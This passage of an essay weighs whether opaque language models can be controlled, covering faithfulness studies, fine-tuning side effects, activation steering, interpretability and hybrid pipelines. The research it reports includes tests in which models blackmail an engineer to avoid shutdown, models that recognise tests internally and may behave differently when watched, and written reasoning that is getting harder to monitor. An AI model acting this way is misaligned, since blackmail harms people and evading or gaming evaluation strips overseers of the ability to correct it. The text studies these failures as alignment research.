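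Short lists of facts are now fairly easy to put into text. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, the model Kimi judged that the two large open models added unsupported information to less than 1% of texts and left out facts in less than 1%. They also sometimes wrote in the wrong language, reversed relations, or used the wrong relation or entity. By Kimi's judgements, at most about 4% of texts had any of these faults. This is the sum of the separate rates, which counts texts with several faults more than once. The true rate may be higher, since Kimi scored texts more leniently than the human annotators did.

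For the newsletter, a plain instruction to a strong model may be enough if an occasional mistake is acceptable. Instructions did much worse in the tests that required using words in an exact order, applying many rules over a long conversation, or copying a long table.

### Training that helps in one place and hurts in another

Further training can also improve faithfulness without a symbolic component, but its effects are hard to foresee. Song and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B in two ways. One version learned from WebNLG. The other learned from texts that a larger model had written about the five kinds of input, including many texts about small parts of an input. These are the average errors per text:

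| Input | Prompted only | Trained on WebNLG | Trained on the larger model's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey results | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Phone specifications | 1.22 | 2.16 | 0.87 |
| Weather forecasts | 6.10 | 16.66 | 4.47 |
| Charts of health data | 2.11 | 2.61 | 0.36 |

The third version made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on everything except weather. It also covered more of the input than the other two versions, so it didn't reduce errors by writing less. Training can therefore give a small network good control over the facts it states, even though people can't interpret its internal workings.

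Training on WebNLG halved the errors on Wikidata facts, which closely resemble WebNLG data, but nearly tripled them on weather forecasts. The 8B version of the model also got worse on weather, while the 32B version improved. Testing only the small model on Wikidata facts would not have revealed the problem.

### Training on stated principles

A more ambitious idea is to teach a model the reasons for a rule, so that it also behaves well in situations the rule's authors did not consider. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on conduct rather than on factual writing. Their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it works as an autonomous agent and can reach its goal by unethical means, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers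 then trained it on different sets of texts:

| Training texts | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An assistant refuses in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| An assistant refuses in similar dilemmas and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More texts of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An assistant advises users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

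Examples that showed only the right action had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave the reasons helped far more. Although the assistant in the advice texts only talks to a user and never has to act, these texts worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test.

The quality of the advice was crucial. A model drafted each piece of advice and then revised it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

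Training on dilemmas like those in the test produced good test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader audit. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The constitution works more like a textbook than a template. Anyone can read it, so it might seem like a form of symbolic guidance, but no code applies it when the finished model runs, and nobody can trace a particular answer back to a particular sentence in it.

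The researchers are cautious about generalizing their results. Later models scored zero on these tests, but the rule for samples without errors covers only cases like those tested, and real use will include others. The researchers also say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work, which makes it harder for them to predict the effects in new settings. Even a small change can matter. They observed that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

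Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some didn't, and they could tell which only by testing.

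Such testing doesn't need much human insight. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents trained a model for about half an hour at a time and kept refining the methods that raised its scores on safety benchmarks. Their best methods worked on a benchmark they had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

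This is control by trial and error. It works on an opaque network because the agents need only a score, but it can only correct faults that somebody has already identified and can measure. Good benchmarks exist for deception, whereas a company that wants its newsletter never to embarrass a new colleague would first have to build a benchmark for that.

### Adding a vector during generation

Activation steering changes the network's internal state directly. As a network processes text, each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation. The program adds another vector to it and lets the remaining layers continue as usual:

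**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Here **h** is the original activation, **v** is a direction associated with some quality, and α sets the strength. A simple way to find a direction for friendliness is to run the network on friendly and neutral texts and subtract the averages:

**v** = average **h** for friendly texts − average **h** for neutral texts

The developer needs only two sets of examples, a suitable layer and a strength that works, and does not have to know what any single number in **v** represents.

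A toy example shows why the strength matters. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, and the model can write only "Welcome" or "John". The score for "Welcome" is the first number plus twice the second, and the score for "John" is twice the first number. The direction for friendliness is (0, 1). Before steering, the activation is (1, 0) at the first word and (3, 0) at the second. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

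| Strength α | "Welcome" as the first word | "John" as the second word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 95% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

At a strength of 1, the item will probably start with "Welcome", but the name is already less certain. At 5, the model will almost certainly write "Welcome Welcome", because the program adds the same vector at every word, including where the text needs a name. Steering is therefore soft control. It shifts probabilities, as a prompt does, and can damage the content while changing the tone.

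*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared prompting and fine-tuning with methods that steer models by editing their internal vectors. On two small Gemma 2 models, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Newer steering methods may have narrowed the gap, but if lack of access to the internal state were the main obstacle to control, one would expect steering to have worked best.

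A feature, a recognizable pattern in a model's activations, can also have a clear meaning without giving researchers a way to control the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work on predicting which features will change a model's behavior when researchers adjust them, which would be unnecessary if every feature with a clear meaning did so.

### Building readable structure into the vectors

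Another approach is to train a network so that its vectors are easier to read. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) considers sentences such as "animal requires oxygen for survival". A person can easily replace "animal" with "bird" and keep the rest. An ordinary network spreads information about the subject over many numbers that also encode other things, so editing those numbers to change the subject may also alter the verb or object.

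Zhang mostly uses variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a sentence into a short vector and a decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. Labels mark the role of each part of the sentence, such as subject, verb or object. Zhang then looks for distinct regions of the vector space that match combinations of role and content, or trains the network to form them. One region might hold sentences with "animal" as the subject, and another those with "require" as the verb. A sentence's vector lies where its regions overlap. To change one part of the sentence's meaning, a program moves the vector into a different region and decodes it.

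Other versions use separate vectors for grammar and meaning, or replace the vector for each token with the nearest entry from a fixed list, which makes the representation more like a set of symbols. Zhang also labels types of inference. From "animal requires oxygen for survival" and "bird is a kind of animal", a model can substitute one term and conclude that a bird requires oxygen, or combine the terms and conclude that both an animal and a bird do. A user can choose between such conclusions by giving the network the type of inference as an extra input.

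Zhang reports better separation of the regions and more local edits, which suggests that designers can make vector spaces more readable. But the evidence comes from small networks and mostly from short scientific statements with regular grammar, which Zhang chose partly because they are easy to analyze. News stories or whole newsletters would be much harder.

Even a clearly labeled region doesn't guarantee the output, because a neural decoder still generates the sentence. Wiseman and colleagues' learned templates had the same weakness.

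### What remains of the argument from opacity

Contrary to the central claim, people can sometimes accurately control a system whose inner workings they cannot interpret. Pre-training, instructions and further training all made models follow specifications more closely, and none of them works by making the vectors readable. Constrained decoding even guarantees some properties of the output without anyone looking inside the network.

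A defender could fairly answer that, for some uses, 90% or even 99% accuracy isn't accurate control, but this doesn't show that opacity causes the remaining errors. A fully readable network could still make mistakes. The type checker that rejected 23% of valid programs was ordinary code, and being readable didn't make its faults less harmful.

The claim that people cannot interpret the vectors is also too strong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested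 but its output did not mention it. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards only the reconstruction, not whether a person would understand the description correctly.

Interpreting neural networks is still difficult, and the results are partial. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, which used to aim to understand the mechanisms fully.

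The argument is weakest at its last step, from readable input to controlled output, because the network turns a template into vectors like any other input. Readability therefore doesn't explain why templates help. The overload explanation and familiarity with the training data fit the experiments better. In Reed and colleagues' study, a simple yes-or-no token worked far better than a more informative one that people could read just as easily.

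Opacity matters much more for prediction. A developer can measure how a model behaves on 3,000 inputs, but needs some reason to believe that the next kind of input will give similar results. Reading the code of a short program can provide that reason, but for a network it comes mainly from experience with similar cases. Such experience did not lead anyone to expect that training on fact triples would increase the errors in weather forecasts almost threefold. Lindsey supports continuing interpretability research partly because it may help developers anticipate how training will shape a model's behavior.

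The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 points to a more serious difficulty. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently in the test than in use. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference, but examining the model's internal states could. This matters a great deal for autonomous agents, but probably very little for a system that only writes two-sentence texts.

A more defensible version of the argument is therefore that people can control an opaque system where they can test it or restrict its output, but have little basis for predicting what it will do elsewhere. This version gives a good reason to use symbolic components, but it favors code that acts on the output over templates and plans that the model only receives as input.

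### The best reply for hybrid systems

Defenders of hybrid generation can accept that a current model with a good prompt is usually faithful and fluent, and still argue that some users need more than good average performance. Tang and colleagues make part of this argument, pointing out that developers of a traditional pipeline can check the result of each stage and change the rules if it is wrong.

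A system is easier to audit if it saves its text plans. Suppose a newsletter wrongly says that John has left IBM. With a saved plan, an auditor can see whether the plan already contained the mistake or the realiser introduced it. With a single prompted model, the auditor has only the input, the output and perhaps some written reasoning, which may be incomplete. This problem seems to be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

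If the model received a saved plan only as input, the plan shows what the system requested but not how the network chose its words. An auditor can fully rely on the plan only where code carried it out.

A developer who corrects a template or a line of code knows exactly which instruction has changed. The engineers who repaired generated programs worked this way and mostly finished within five minutes. Repaired code still needs testing, but its results don't vary from run to run. A prompt is just as quick to edit, but the developer then has to generate new texts to find out whether the edit worked and whether it changed anything else. Training is slower and can have larger side effects.

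**Guarantees.** Suppose a bank uses a model to write a million letters a year, and 0.1% of them contain the wrong interest rate. That is an excellent error rate for a language model, but 1,000 letters are still wrong. If a program inserts the interest rate from the database and blocks any other figure in that place, the model cannot cause this error, though the database or the sentence around the number could still be wrong.

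This reply is strong, but it doesn't support every hybrid system. A template or plan in the prompt offers no guarantee, and it becomes less useful as models improve, because they leave out less and write fewer clumsy sentences without it. An enforced value, or a plan that is saved and executed, stays useful however good the model becomes, because the bank can use it to show a customer or a regulator where the number came from.
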